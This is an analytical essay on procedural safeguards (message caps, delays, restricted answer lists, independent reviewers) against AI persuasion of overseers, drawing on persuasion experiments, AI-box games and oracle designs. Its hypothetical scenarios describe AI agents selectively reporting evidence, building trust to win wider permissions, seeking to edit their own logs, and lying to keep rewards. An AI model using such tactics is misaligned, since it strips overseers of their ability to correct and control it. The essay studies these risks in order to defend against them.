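# Procedural safeguards that limit how far an AI can persuade its human overseers

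## Why overseers may need protection from persuasion, and what a procedure can do

Organisations that use AI systems usually appoint an overseer, a person with the authority to approve the systems' proposals, correct them, restrict them or shut them down. Overseers need information to use this authority well, and they get much of it from the AI system itself, through its reports, requests and answers to questions. A system whose messages may change an overseer's decision is a persuader, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. Procedural safeguards are rules that limit how much the system may send, in what form, to how many people and how soon before a decision. They apply to every message, regardless of its content.

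Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little help, to maintain its servers. The agent may read the logs and test repairs on a copy of the system, but an engineer has to apply each repair. The agent asks for permission to apply repairs itself, at any hour, including repairs to the software that records its own actions. It argues that outages last longer at night because it has to wait for someone to wake up, and that the engineers have accepted its last two hundred proposals without a change. Even if all of this is true, granting the request may be a very bad decision, because an agent that can edit the record of its own actions can hide what it does. The engineers have to decide, but the agent can put far more work into its case than they can put into examining it.

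### The argument that oversight may be hollow

If the agent can talk the engineers into any decision, their authority over it is worth very little. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The company relies on the engineers to refuse harmful requests.
2. The engineers decide largely on what the agent tells them.
3. The agent will sometimes argue for a harmful request, because it has goals the company does not share or because it has made a mistake.
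4. When it does, its arguments will bring the engineers round.
5. Nothing else stops the harm after they approve.

The company can work on most of these directly. It can give the engineers their own instruments, so that they depend less on the agent's account, and it can keep permissions easy to withdraw. Developers can try to build agents with better goals. Only the claim that the agent's arguments will persuade the engineers depends on how persuasive the agent is. That claim is plainly false if the agent is a clumsy persuader and true by definition if nobody can resist it.

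Suppose the agent makes 100 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Engineers who reason well might approve 90% of the sound requests and 20% of the harmful ones. They would then approve 81 sound requests and 2 harmful ones, so about 2% of the approved requests would be harmful. Now suppose the agent argues so well that the engineers also approve 90% of the harmful requests. They would approve 81 sound requests and 9 harmful ones, so 10% of the approved requests would be harmful, the same share as before review. The engineers would still reject ten requests, but their review would no longer separate harmful requests from sound ones. An approval is evidence that a request is sound only to the extent that engineers are more likely to approve sound requests than harmful ones. In this example, the ratio of the two approval rates falls from 4.5 to 1.

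Oversight can be ineffective even without persuasion. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, repeat a legal scholar's warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell", and they describe systems in which a person ticks a box although nobody designed the system to respect that person's judgement. In their account, all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures, which can be lost through familiar problems such as boredom, alert fatigue and fading skills. A persuasive AI adds another, since it can lead an attentive and well-trained engineer to mistake a failure for a success. Manheim and Homewood also say that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips, but not for a lack of the understanding needed to spot a certain kind of failure.

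Engineers who sense trouble will probably question the agent, which is a weaker check than it sounds. Dylan Walsh, in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The harder the consultants pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. GPT-4 is an old model, and it need not have been plotting anything to respond this way. The article recommends that people validate an AI's output outside the chat, which keeps the AI from arguing for its answers while people check them.

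*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a 2026 essay, describes a more worrying scenario. A politician's AI adviser, after a long run of good advice, sets out to convince her that a trusted human colleague is undermining her. The evidence arrives over a month from several directions, and most of it traces back to the same AI. The essay claims that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dropping a loyal colleague, but leaves aside whether an AI could make anyone believe that 1+1=3. The weaker claim is enough for the hollow-oversight argument, because widening an agent's permissions is much less crazy than dropping a loyal colleague.

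A commenter on that essay objected that the problem is deference rather than persuasion, because decision-makers will defer to AI systems that are so competent. Governments have always had technical advisers with biases and agendas, the commenter wrote, and these advisers have influence without being irresistible. The author replied that no human adviser ever reached so many decision-makers at once or handled so much of what they read, and that decision-makers used to do most of the thinking themselves.

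The disagreement is partly about words, but it also has practical consequences. An engineer who approves every request because the agent has always been right isn't relying on its arguments, so shortening them will not help. Procedural safeguards are for people who still weigh the agent's arguments and may misjudge them.

### Three grades of persuader

Wei Dai, an independent researcher who has written on AI safety for many years, contributed a good deal to the general worry about human judgement. Machine-learning systems often fail badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values and judgement to be different. People may judge sensibly in only a small range of situations.

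An AI that is trying to help might, at a person's request, produce a moral or philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. Someone might also use an AI to manipulate people on purpose, and Dai thinks the attacker has the advantage in this case. A system can learn to manipulate by trial and error, because it is easy to measure whether the target changed their mind. Defence requires telling manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

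Others have answered that people can reason explicitly and notice when something feels off, and that explicit reasoning has served humans well in places far from where they evolved. Dai grants that explicit reasoning may settle on correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with well-meaning people, but says it is often wrong in the short run.

How much of this matters depends on what kind of persuader the overseer faces. An expert-level persuader is about as persuasive as the best humans, or moderately better. A gradual superhuman persuader is far better than any human but needs repeated or lengthy contact. A single-message persuader, which is hypothetical, can get the decision it wants with one short message.

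In experiments reported in 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than expert human persuaders. It is unclear whether much stronger persuaders will follow. A commenter on the short essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed that superhuman persuasion would arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution shaped human minds for persuading one another and hardly at all for mathematics. The commenter also doubted this guess because language models were already so persuasive, and the 2026 experiments add to that doubt. A weaker version of the evolutionary argument might still hold. If humans are already close to the limit of how persuasive anything can be, AI systems could surpass them, but only slightly.

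*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage in persuasion would be enough. It reports a friend's objection that society, unlike a computer, notices strange events and pushes back, and replies that some historical figures took power anyway. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks resistance always works, but it is poor evidence about whether a particular engineer would agree to a particular request, because famous cases leave out the would-be leaders whom nobody followed.

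*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a list of proposed defences, places persuasion on a spectrum from gradual to instant. At the gradual end, an AI builds trust, charms people and reports selectively, as salesmen and courtiers do. At the instant end, it finds an input that bypasses conscious thought, something like an optical illusion for the whole mind. The list assumes that instant persuasion does not exist, or at least that the AI systems in question cannot produce it.

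It quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who said in 2023 that he was confident no ten words could make him take his own life, however intelligent the writer. The list's author mostly agrees, and thinks ten common English words are probably safe, but is less sure about ten arbitrary strings of symbols and much less confident about five seconds of unrestricted audio.

No one has shown that a single-message persuader is possible. There is some reason to think it would be very hard to build, since people differ from one another, vary from day to day and reveal only some of their thoughts. There must also be a length below which no amount of intelligence helps, because a one-character message cannot carry much of an argument, but these points don't establish what that length is.

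Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, kept hearing that a dangerous AI would be harmless inside a sealed computer. He replied that "Humans are not secure systems" and that a superintelligence would simply persuade someone to let it out. To support this claim, long before AI systems could hold a serious conversation, he played the AI in a series of role-plays called the AI-box experiments, against a "gatekeeper" who could release him or refuse.

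Yudkowsky (2008) reported five games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* He won the first two, for stakes of $10 and $20, against people who had said they could not imagine any words that would change their minds. After others offered him thousands of dollars, he played three more games, won one, lost two and stopped. Both sides agreed never to reveal what happened during the games, so that nobody could read the record and claim that they would have held out.

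Later players report mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a defeat for the human side in the standard two-hour text format. Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes the AI player's loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

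This evidence is thin. Yudkowsky was the only persuader in the five games, his opponents were volunteers, and no transcripts are available. The gatekeepers knew that no AI existed and that a release would at worst cost them some money. The persuader was also human, so the games cannot show what a superhuman one could do. They do suggest that people's confidence that they can resist persuasion is a poor guide to whether they can.

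### Filtering and its problems

The obvious remedy is content filtering, which means checking messages before the overseer reads them and blocking or altering some based on their content. The server company could have a second AI read everything the agent writes and remove whatever is misleading.

There is a good argument that a competent filter can protect overseers from manipulation. An agent that chooses its words for their effect on overseers must be able to predict that effect, and a filter of equal ability can make the same prediction and warn the overseers. On this view, recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it.

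One difficulty is that the filter has less information than the agent. Suppose the agent drafts twenty reasonable paragraphs and sends the one most likely to win approval. The filter receives only that paragraph, and cannot easily tell whether it is convincing because the request is sound or because the agent picked it out of twenty. Over many messages, the filter may detect that the errors are all in the same direction, but by then the engineers have read the messages. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* assumes that neither people nor automated systems can easily detect persuasion, and notes that many more defences become available if this assumption is wrong.

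Selective use of evidence makes detection even harder, because a message can mislead without containing a false sentence for a filter to remove. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that much AI persuasion would consist of highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. For example, the agent's claim that two hundred of its proposals were accepted is true and relevant, but the agent didn't mention that all of them may have been trivial.

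Whoever runs the filter decides which messages reach the engineers, and therefore what they know about their own servers. If another AI runs it, the company has two systems to oversee, and the second shapes everything the engineers learn about the first. A manager with a stake in the outcome may be a worse choice. Even a filter that is run honestly can go wrong when the engineers choose its settings, because many people would rather not hear certain things.

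The most damaging mistake is to remove true bad news. Suppose the agent adds to its request that the backups have been failing silently for six weeks. This looks like manipulation because it is alarming, pushes the engineers towards approval, and comes from a party with an interest in alarming them. But if it is true, the engineers urgently need to know it.

### What a procedure can do

A reader of one AI-box account remarked that, faced with a plausible argument from a real AI in a box, he would think about it overnight and ask some other intelligent people. The rules of the game forbid both. The gatekeeper must keep talking, alone, for the full two hours and can release the AI at any moment, which is a very poor arrangement for an overseer.

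A procedural safeguard changes the arrangement and leaves the content alone. It is a rule on the amount, form, timing or audience of messages that applies whatever the messages say. There are five families, and the server company could try any of them:

- Limits on length and speed: the agent gets one page per request and may not send a second page the same day.
- Narrow channels: the engineers put questions to which the agent can answer only yes or no, or pick from a short list.
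- Delays: nobody may approve a request until two days after the agent's last message about it.
- Structured arguments: the agent must set out its case in a fixed form, with a source for each claim, or a second AI must argue the opposite side.
- Several independent overseers: three engineers read the request separately and vote before they talk to each other.

Under any of these rules the agent can still report that the backups have failed, at least if someone asks the right question, and no censor has to decide whether the report is manipulative. The rules are also easy to check, because anyone can count pages or days, while only a very good judge can tell whether a paragraph is fair. The line between these rules and filtering is not perfectly sharp, though. A rule that every claim must have a source is about form, but someone who rejects sources they find unconvincing has started to filter.

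A procedure that ignores content restricts good persuasion along with bad, even though overseers ought to change their minds when they hear good reasons. The agent's argument helps an engineer who approves the request because night outages really do last longer and the risks really are small, but it misleads one who approves because of a false claim, a one-sided selection of true claims, or weariness. A page limit shortens both kinds of argument equally, and a two-day delay holds up a sound repair along with a harmful one.

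So a procedure is worth having only if it weakens misleading arguments more than sound ones. In the invented example, with the agent at full strength, the engineers approve 81 sound requests and 9 harmful ones. If a new rule cut these to 54 and 6, it would do no better than refusing a third of the approvals at random. If it cut them to 54 and 3, the engineers would still lose 27 sound requests, but the harmful share of their approvals would fall from 10% to about 5%, so the review would again be helping to distinguish sound requests from harmful ones.

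There is reason to expect the better result, because time and second opinions give people a chance to check, and a true claim should survive checking more often than a false one. But it isn't guaranteed. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* gives the example of tobacco executives, who maintained that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them, and its author generally doubts that the truth wins out. Even if a procedure favours the truth, the company has to decide whether avoiding six harmful approvals is worth blocking 27 repairs that should have gone ahead. It probably is if the worst of the six would let the agent erase its own records.

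## Limits on the length and speed of the exchange

To keep the agent brief, the server company could cap the words in each message, make the agent wait before each reply, cap the number of turns in a session, or cap the agent's total contact with each engineer over several weeks. Limiting one of these doesn't limit the others. If the agent can send only 55 words per message, but sends six messages in a daily session with each engineer, each engineer will still read about 6,600 words from it over a month of working days.

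There is good evidence about short, slow messages, less about the number of turns, and almost none about contact over weeks, which may matter most against an AI that persuades people gradually.

### Holding an AI to human speed

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They published the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November.

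In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Conversations ran from 2 to 10 turns, with a median of 6 turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between those who chatted with a persuader and the control group, adjusted for initial ratings.

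Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online, and others had won a four-round persuasion tournament. The elite debaters, including world championship competitors, first had about an hour and a half of practice conversations. Later, 43 of them returned after using a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers from a British firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

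The AI systems beat all of these groups. They moved people by an average of 13.9 percentage points (pp) in the first two experiments. They led the elite debaters by 4.6 pp in the pooled analysis and by 6.0 pp in the first experiment alone. They led the canvassers by 5.9 pp. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

In the fourth experiment, an AI and the canvassers asked participants to donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers. Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gave this lead as 10.8 pence, the figure in the June version.

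Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 percentage points) than among less-informed ones (7.0 percentage points).

The second experiment comes closest to testing a procedural safeguard, although Hackenburg and colleagues ran it to explain why the AI was winning. They made some of the AI systems write at about the length and pace of an elite debater.

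| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before each message | Persuasive effect compared with the AI at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 pp lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 pp lower |
| AI at human pace | 55 | 92 | 4.2 pp lower |
| AI at full speed | 294 | under 1 | n/a |

Coaching the debaters had not closed the gap between them and the AI, but making the AI slower and briefer did. The estimated difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

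### Why fewer words persuade less

At human pace, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

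Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. They rated the human-pace AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how understood it made them feel fell by only about half as much.

This is still a correlation among 13 group averages, and it has several possible explanations. Each extra claim may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular reader. Or readers may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, but the effect of a cap depends on which is right. If engineers are impressed by length, a cap removes a bad reason for approving requests. If the agent is searching for the argument that works on a particular engineer,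 a cap slows the search, but the agent may already have found it after a few months of working with that engineer.

The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The word limit probably accounted for most of the effect. Conversations with the human-pace AI lasted 6.4 turns on average, against 6.5 at full speed, so it delivered less text because its messages were shorter, not because of the waiting.

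The delay may also have helped by giving people time to think of objections. But it may have made the AI more persuasive by making it seem more human, since its ratings for human-likeness rose by 7.5 points. Settling this would require testing short messages sent quickly and long messages sent slowly.

### What a word limit is worth

Slowing the AI to human pace cut its output from about 1,900 words per conversation to roughly 350. Its persuasive effect fell from 13.9 to about 9.7 percentage points, which is still 70% of the original. The 350 words from a whole conversation would fit on the single page that the server company might allow for each request.

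The returns from extra claims seem to diminish quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims. On that scale, a line through the two AI results falls by about 2.6 pp each time the number of claims halves. If the line continued to lower numbers, an AI making 6 claims would still move people by about 7 pp, and one making 3 claims by about 4.5 pp. Nobody has tested an AI with so few claims, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a cap must be very tight to remove most of the effect.

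There is no reliable way to convert effects on opinions about public policy into effects on decisions about server permissions. But if a cap removed 30% of the agent's influence in the invented example, where its arguments raise approvals of harmful requests from 2 to 9, the engineers would approve about 7 harmful requests. If approvals of sound requests stayed at 81, the harmful share of approvals would fall from 10% to 8%.

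The cap is more useful for bringing the agent's persuasiveness back to a level that organisations already know than for making the agent harmless. The company has dealt with clever consultants and salespeople before. They have sometimes fooled it, but it has some idea of what to do about them.

The 70% figure may be too low for an agent that adapts to the limit. The experimenters told every AI to argue with facts, which was the best strategy known for conversations without a length limit but may not be the best for 55 words. An agent under a cap also has more reason to choose its words carefully, perhaps by writing many drafts and sending the most persuasive one.

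Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this kind of selection without a length limit. They ran three large survey experiments in which UK adults discussed politics with 19 language models. In some conversations, a second model, trained to predict which reply would change the participant's mind most, chose the best of 12 or 20 drafts. This added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of models that companies had already trained extensively. Selection gives today's persuaders a small advantage, but it might give a much larger one to a superhuman persuader that works gradually, because that persuader would write better drafts and choose among them more accurately.

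An AI that could persuade its overseers with a single message would defeat any word limit long enough to fit that message. Even 55 words allow an enormous number of different messages, so some designs limit the agent's answers to a few bits instead.

### Whether a word limit favours the truth

The evidence gives little reason to expect a word limit to weaken misleading arguments more than sound ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). If engineers read in the same way, a word limit will weaken a sound request about as much as a harmful one.

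The limit can work better if the engineers check the remaining claims. In an hour, an engineer can spend five minutes on each of 12 claims, but only about a minute and a half on each of 37. The participants in these experiments were chatting online and had no particular reason to check anything. Engineers have their own instruments and a lot to lose, so they may benefit more from a shorter list.

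A limit may also discourage padding. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to argue by presenting information. It made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under a different instruction. An agent with room for only three claims has less need for doubtful ones. But a dishonest agent could use the space for its three most misleading claims and blame the word limit for everything it left out.

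Some true and important arguments need a long explanation. Fifty-five words are enough to report that the backups have failed, but not to explain how three services will interact to corrupt the customer database next month. The company can reduce this problem by capping only the agent's argument and letting the engineers read logs and manuals without limit. This works only if the agent neither writes those documents nor chooses which ones the engineers see, since it could otherwise use them to extend its argument.

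Enforcing a length limit also takes care. Hackenburg and colleagues asked AI systems to write short messages, but some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each system a new target every day, set to bring its overall average to 51 words. If p is the share of the planned sample already collected and M is the average message length so far, the next day's target was (51 − pM) / (1 − p) words. A system that had averaged 60 words by the halfway point would get a target of 42.

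This kept the average close to that of the debaters, which was enough for the experiment. It would not work as a safeguard, because an agent could write ten very short messages and use the words it saved to make the one that matters much longer. The company should use software that rejects every message over the limit, rather than rely on an instruction to the agent.

### Limits on turns and session time

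Each turn gives the agent a chance to learn the engineer's objections and answer them. An agent limited to one message must guess those objections in advance. The 2026 experiments did not test a cap on turns, so the closest evidence comes from the 2025 experiments, in which some participants read a single 200-word message and others had a conversation.

Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 percentage points, or 41%, more persuasive than a single message from the model. With the larger model GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. Removing all replies therefore reduced the persuasive effect by about 29% for GPT-4o and 34% for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this result contrasts sharply with recent smaller studies. If conversation is less of an advantage than they found, a cap on turns would reduce persuasion even less.

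The comparison also confounds the number of turns with the amount of text, because participants who had a conversation read more. Extra claims probably do not explain the whole difference. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 pp, so it would take ten or twelve extra claims to add 3 or 3.6 pp, and the average conversation contained only 5.6 claims. The back-and-forth probably accounts for some of the difference, although a slope estimated across different prompts allows only a rough calculation.

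A cap on turns limits how many questions overseers can ask. An engineer who gets only three questions may use them up before reaching the one that exposes the problem. But extra turns spent arguing with the agent may only make it argue harder, as happened to the consultants in Walsh's account. It may be better to let the agent argue for its request once and then let engineers ask as many factual questions as they like, with short answers and no further argument from the agent.

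Companies have capped turns for other reasons, and those caps may not be low enough to protect an overseer. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day because long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Users could start again as soon as a session ended. A five-turn limit would also have made little difference to the 2026 experiments, where the median conversation had six turns.

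Short sessions can also be persuasive. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. People's choice of president is probably harder to change than their view of a software permission. One proposal combines a four-minute limit with regular breaks. That limit is shorter than the typical conversation in any of these experiments, but there is no sign that persuasion stops working below some number of minutes.

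### Contact over weeks

The effect of one conversation fades. In the first three experiments of 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

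Because persuasive effects fade, it helps to wait before making a decision, but an agent that works with the same engineers every day can renew its influence before it fades. If each conversation adds 10 percentage points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, then with one conversation a month the effect just after a conversation would settle at about 17 points. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it would settle above 50 points.

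The last number is not credible because it assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject works as well as the first. In practice, people have less room to change their minds after each conversation, and persuaders run out of new arguments. Still, the calculation shows why the frequency of contact might matter more than the length of any single message. It may also understate how long some of the influence lasts. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, almost none would be left after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up found that 14% of the AI's effect remained.

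It is unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations on one subject add up. Many participants in the 2026 experiments took part in several sessions, but within each experiment they discussed a different issue each time. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repetition sustains or compounds the effects. Their persuaders were also strangers to the participants, unlike an agent that has already made two hundred good proposals to its overseers. They point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

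Long contact might be dangerous because it lets an AI learn about the person it is talking to, but there is some evidence that this kind of knowledge has so far added little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information such as the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their politics raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 pp on average and never by more than 1 pp. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that has watched an engineer make decisions for six months has far more useful information, such as which risks she worries about and when she is tired.

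A limit on total contact is harder to apply than a word limit. The server agent sends the engineers formal requests, but it also writes status reports, incident summaries and comments in the code. An agent limited to two minutes of conversation a day could still make the same case for months in its incident summaries. To limit total contact, the company has to count all of this text.

### An AI whose goals end with the session

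Another approach is to give the AI no reason to influence anything beyond the current session. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical design of this kind called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It sends the operator short texts, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Each session, or episode, has a fixed number of steps, m. BoMAI chooses each action to maximise the expected sum of the remaining rewards in the current episode and gives no weight to later rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and every remaining step earns zero.

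The argument that this makes the AI safe goes as follows:

1. BoMAI acts only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then, the episode is over and the operator has already given its rewards.
4. So BoMAI gains nothing by influencing the outside world.

The argument requires BoMAI to believe that its rewards are fixed when the door opens, but BoMAI learns its beliefs from experience. It might come to believe instead that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. As long as nobody has tampered with the computer, that belief fits BoMAI's experience just as well as the correct one. If BoMAI held it, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the number.

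Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra units make the starting weight about a thousand times smaller. They assume that a model of the room and the outside world needs more memory than a model of the room alone. From this, they prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof concerns the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

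The design removes a reason to seek power, but BoMAI still has a reason to persuade, because the operator gives the rewards and it benefits from anything that pleases the operator. Cohen and colleagues accept that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, and an incentive to give correct ones only to the extent that the operator can recognise them. They do not consider this dangerous, since people can notice bad answers and change the set-up.

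In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), an online post about the design, Wei Dai objected that BoMAI would take over the operator's mind to get the maximum reward, if it could. The operator might then leave the room with a bad but extremely persuasive set of ideas and spread them, even though BoMAI had no incentive to cause this. Cohen replied that disasters of this sort are unlikely when nothing is aiming for them. That seems right for most side effects, but ideas that are very good at persuading one person are more likely than most to persuade others.

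One participant in the discussion estimated a greater than 90% chance that something like hypnosis would be BoMAI's best strategy if the episode allowed enough interactions and long enough answers. The participant suggested limiting both. A BoMAI-like agent therefore still needs a cap even though its goals end with the episode, because that rule removes its reason to prepare for the next episode but doesn't limit how far it can influence the operator during the current one.

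Dai also described a problem with ending the rewards when the door opens. If the operator lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, BoMAI has an incentive to say no even when the true answer is yes, because an operator who rushes to hospital will stop giving it rewards. A similar problem could affect any session limit under which an AI loses something when the person leaves. Cohen conceded that the design suits only tasks the operator can judge without leaving the room.

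A numerical example shows the difference between this kind of agent and one that plans across sessions. Suppose the server agent can give the engineers a frank report on Monday, which earns a rating of 0.8, or a cautious one, which earns 0.6 but builds trust. On Tuesday it will ask for wider permissions, and it can expect a rating of 0.5 for that request if Monday's report was frank, or 0.9 if it was cautious.

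A frank report is worth 0.8 to the agent now and 0.5 later, while a report that builds trust is worth 0.6 now and 0.9 later. An agent that cares only about the current session gives the frank report, but one that plans ahead chooses to build trust, because the total is 1.5 rather than 1.3. Limiting both messages to one page does not change this, unless a page is too short to build trust or to make use of it. The agent that plans ahead can also split a long argument into pages and deliver one each day, keeping every session within the limit.

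An AI with bounded goals still needs a limit on total contact. BoMAI learns from all its earlier episodes, so it can get better at persuading a particular operator without planning to. Erasing the AI's memory between sessions would stop this learning, but the engineers would still remember what it had told them.

The company also needs a way to tell whether its agent plans ahead or is short-sighted. An agent that plans ahead might behave like a short-sighted one for months, particularly if it has learned that the company trusts short-sighted agents more. Until the engineers can tell the two apart, they should count the agent's words across all its sessions and treat a run of unusually agreeable sessions with some suspicion.

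## Narrow channels: restricting what the AI can answer

In a narrow channel, people write the possible answers, and the AI can only choose among them. If there are eight answers, the engineers can read them all before they ask anything and look for any that could lead an engineer to make a bad decision. Nobody could check every possible free-text message this way. If each word of a 55-word message can be any of 1,000 common words, there are 10^165 possible messages.

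The idea of restricting an AI's answers comes from research on oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle cannot act directly, but people can act on its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats an argument from 2012 that isolating an AI in this way guarantees little if its aims conflict with those of its users. Some designs therefore also limit the answers an oracle can give.

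### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from very pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and values its own release above everything else, and at least one thing it could say would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that may say anything will find that message and send it. Their low-bandwidth oracle never gets the option:

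1. People write a list of permitted answers, L, and make sure that none of them would lead to harm.
2. They ask a question, and the oracle picks one answer from L. It cannot add a comment.
3. They act on the answer, see what happens and give the oracle a reward.
4. The episode ends, and nothing that happens later affects that reward.

Suppose an oracle has to pick, from a list L of companies, the one whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company o at the end of the week. With five companies, the oracle earns 1 for the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. The reward can also be subjective. People can simply wait and judge whether they like the result, because a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they are hoping for.

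The protection doesn't depend on how intelligent the oracle is, because any oracle must choose from the same eight answers. A more persuasive oracle is more likely to find the most damaging answer, but it can't do more damage than that answer does. If the engineers can accept the worst answer on the list, they can accept any oracle restricted to the list. Unlike a content filter, the list doesn't have to improve as the AI does.

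Restricting the AI to a list of answers only works if people write the list. If the server agent drafts four options and the engineers pick one, the agent can persuade them through the wording of the options.

The guarantee also holds only if no listed answer leads to harm. For general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting everything shorter. Nobody knows that length, so the company would need a large safety margin.

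### Counting the possible answers

People can check a short list by reading it. For a longer one they need an estimate. Suppose each answer has a probability p of setting off a harmful reaction in whoever reads it, independently of the other answers. A channel of b bits allows 2^b answers, so the chance that at least one of them is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^(2^b). A perfect persuader would find the harmful answer if it existed, so this is also the chance that the persuader succeeds. With p set at one in a million, the results are:

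| Bits | Possible answers | Chance that a harmful one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

While the risk is small, each extra bit roughly doubles it. A company that wanted to stay below 1% could afford 13 bits.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in a thousand, the chance for 10 bits would be 64%. The assumption of independence matters less for short channels. Even without it, the chance that at least one answer is harmful cannot exceed 2^b × p, which at one in a million is about 0.1% for 10 bits. For 20 bits that limit is above 100%, so it provides no protection.

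Allowing more detailed answers can quickly widen a channel. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which is less than two bits. It warns that letting the oracle give a probability to three significant figures would increase the risk. That format allows roughly a thousand answers, or about 10 bits. The paper adds that more precise answers may save some follow-up questions, which would offset part of the increase.

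### The power to choose

The table covers strange reactions, in which an innocent-looking answer makes someone do something terrible. The ordinary danger is that someone acts on a wrong answer, which can be disastrous even when the answer is a single bit. If the engineers ask the agent whether it should have permission to apply its own repairs, and intend to do as it says, a "yes" has far more than a one-in-a-million chance of doing harm.

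Whether a list of allowed answers is safe depends on the question and on what the engineers plan to do with the answer. A reasonable test is whether the company would accept the result if its worst enemy chose from the list. It might let an enemy choose the order in which to update eight similar servers, but it wouldn't let one decide whether to keep or delete the backups.

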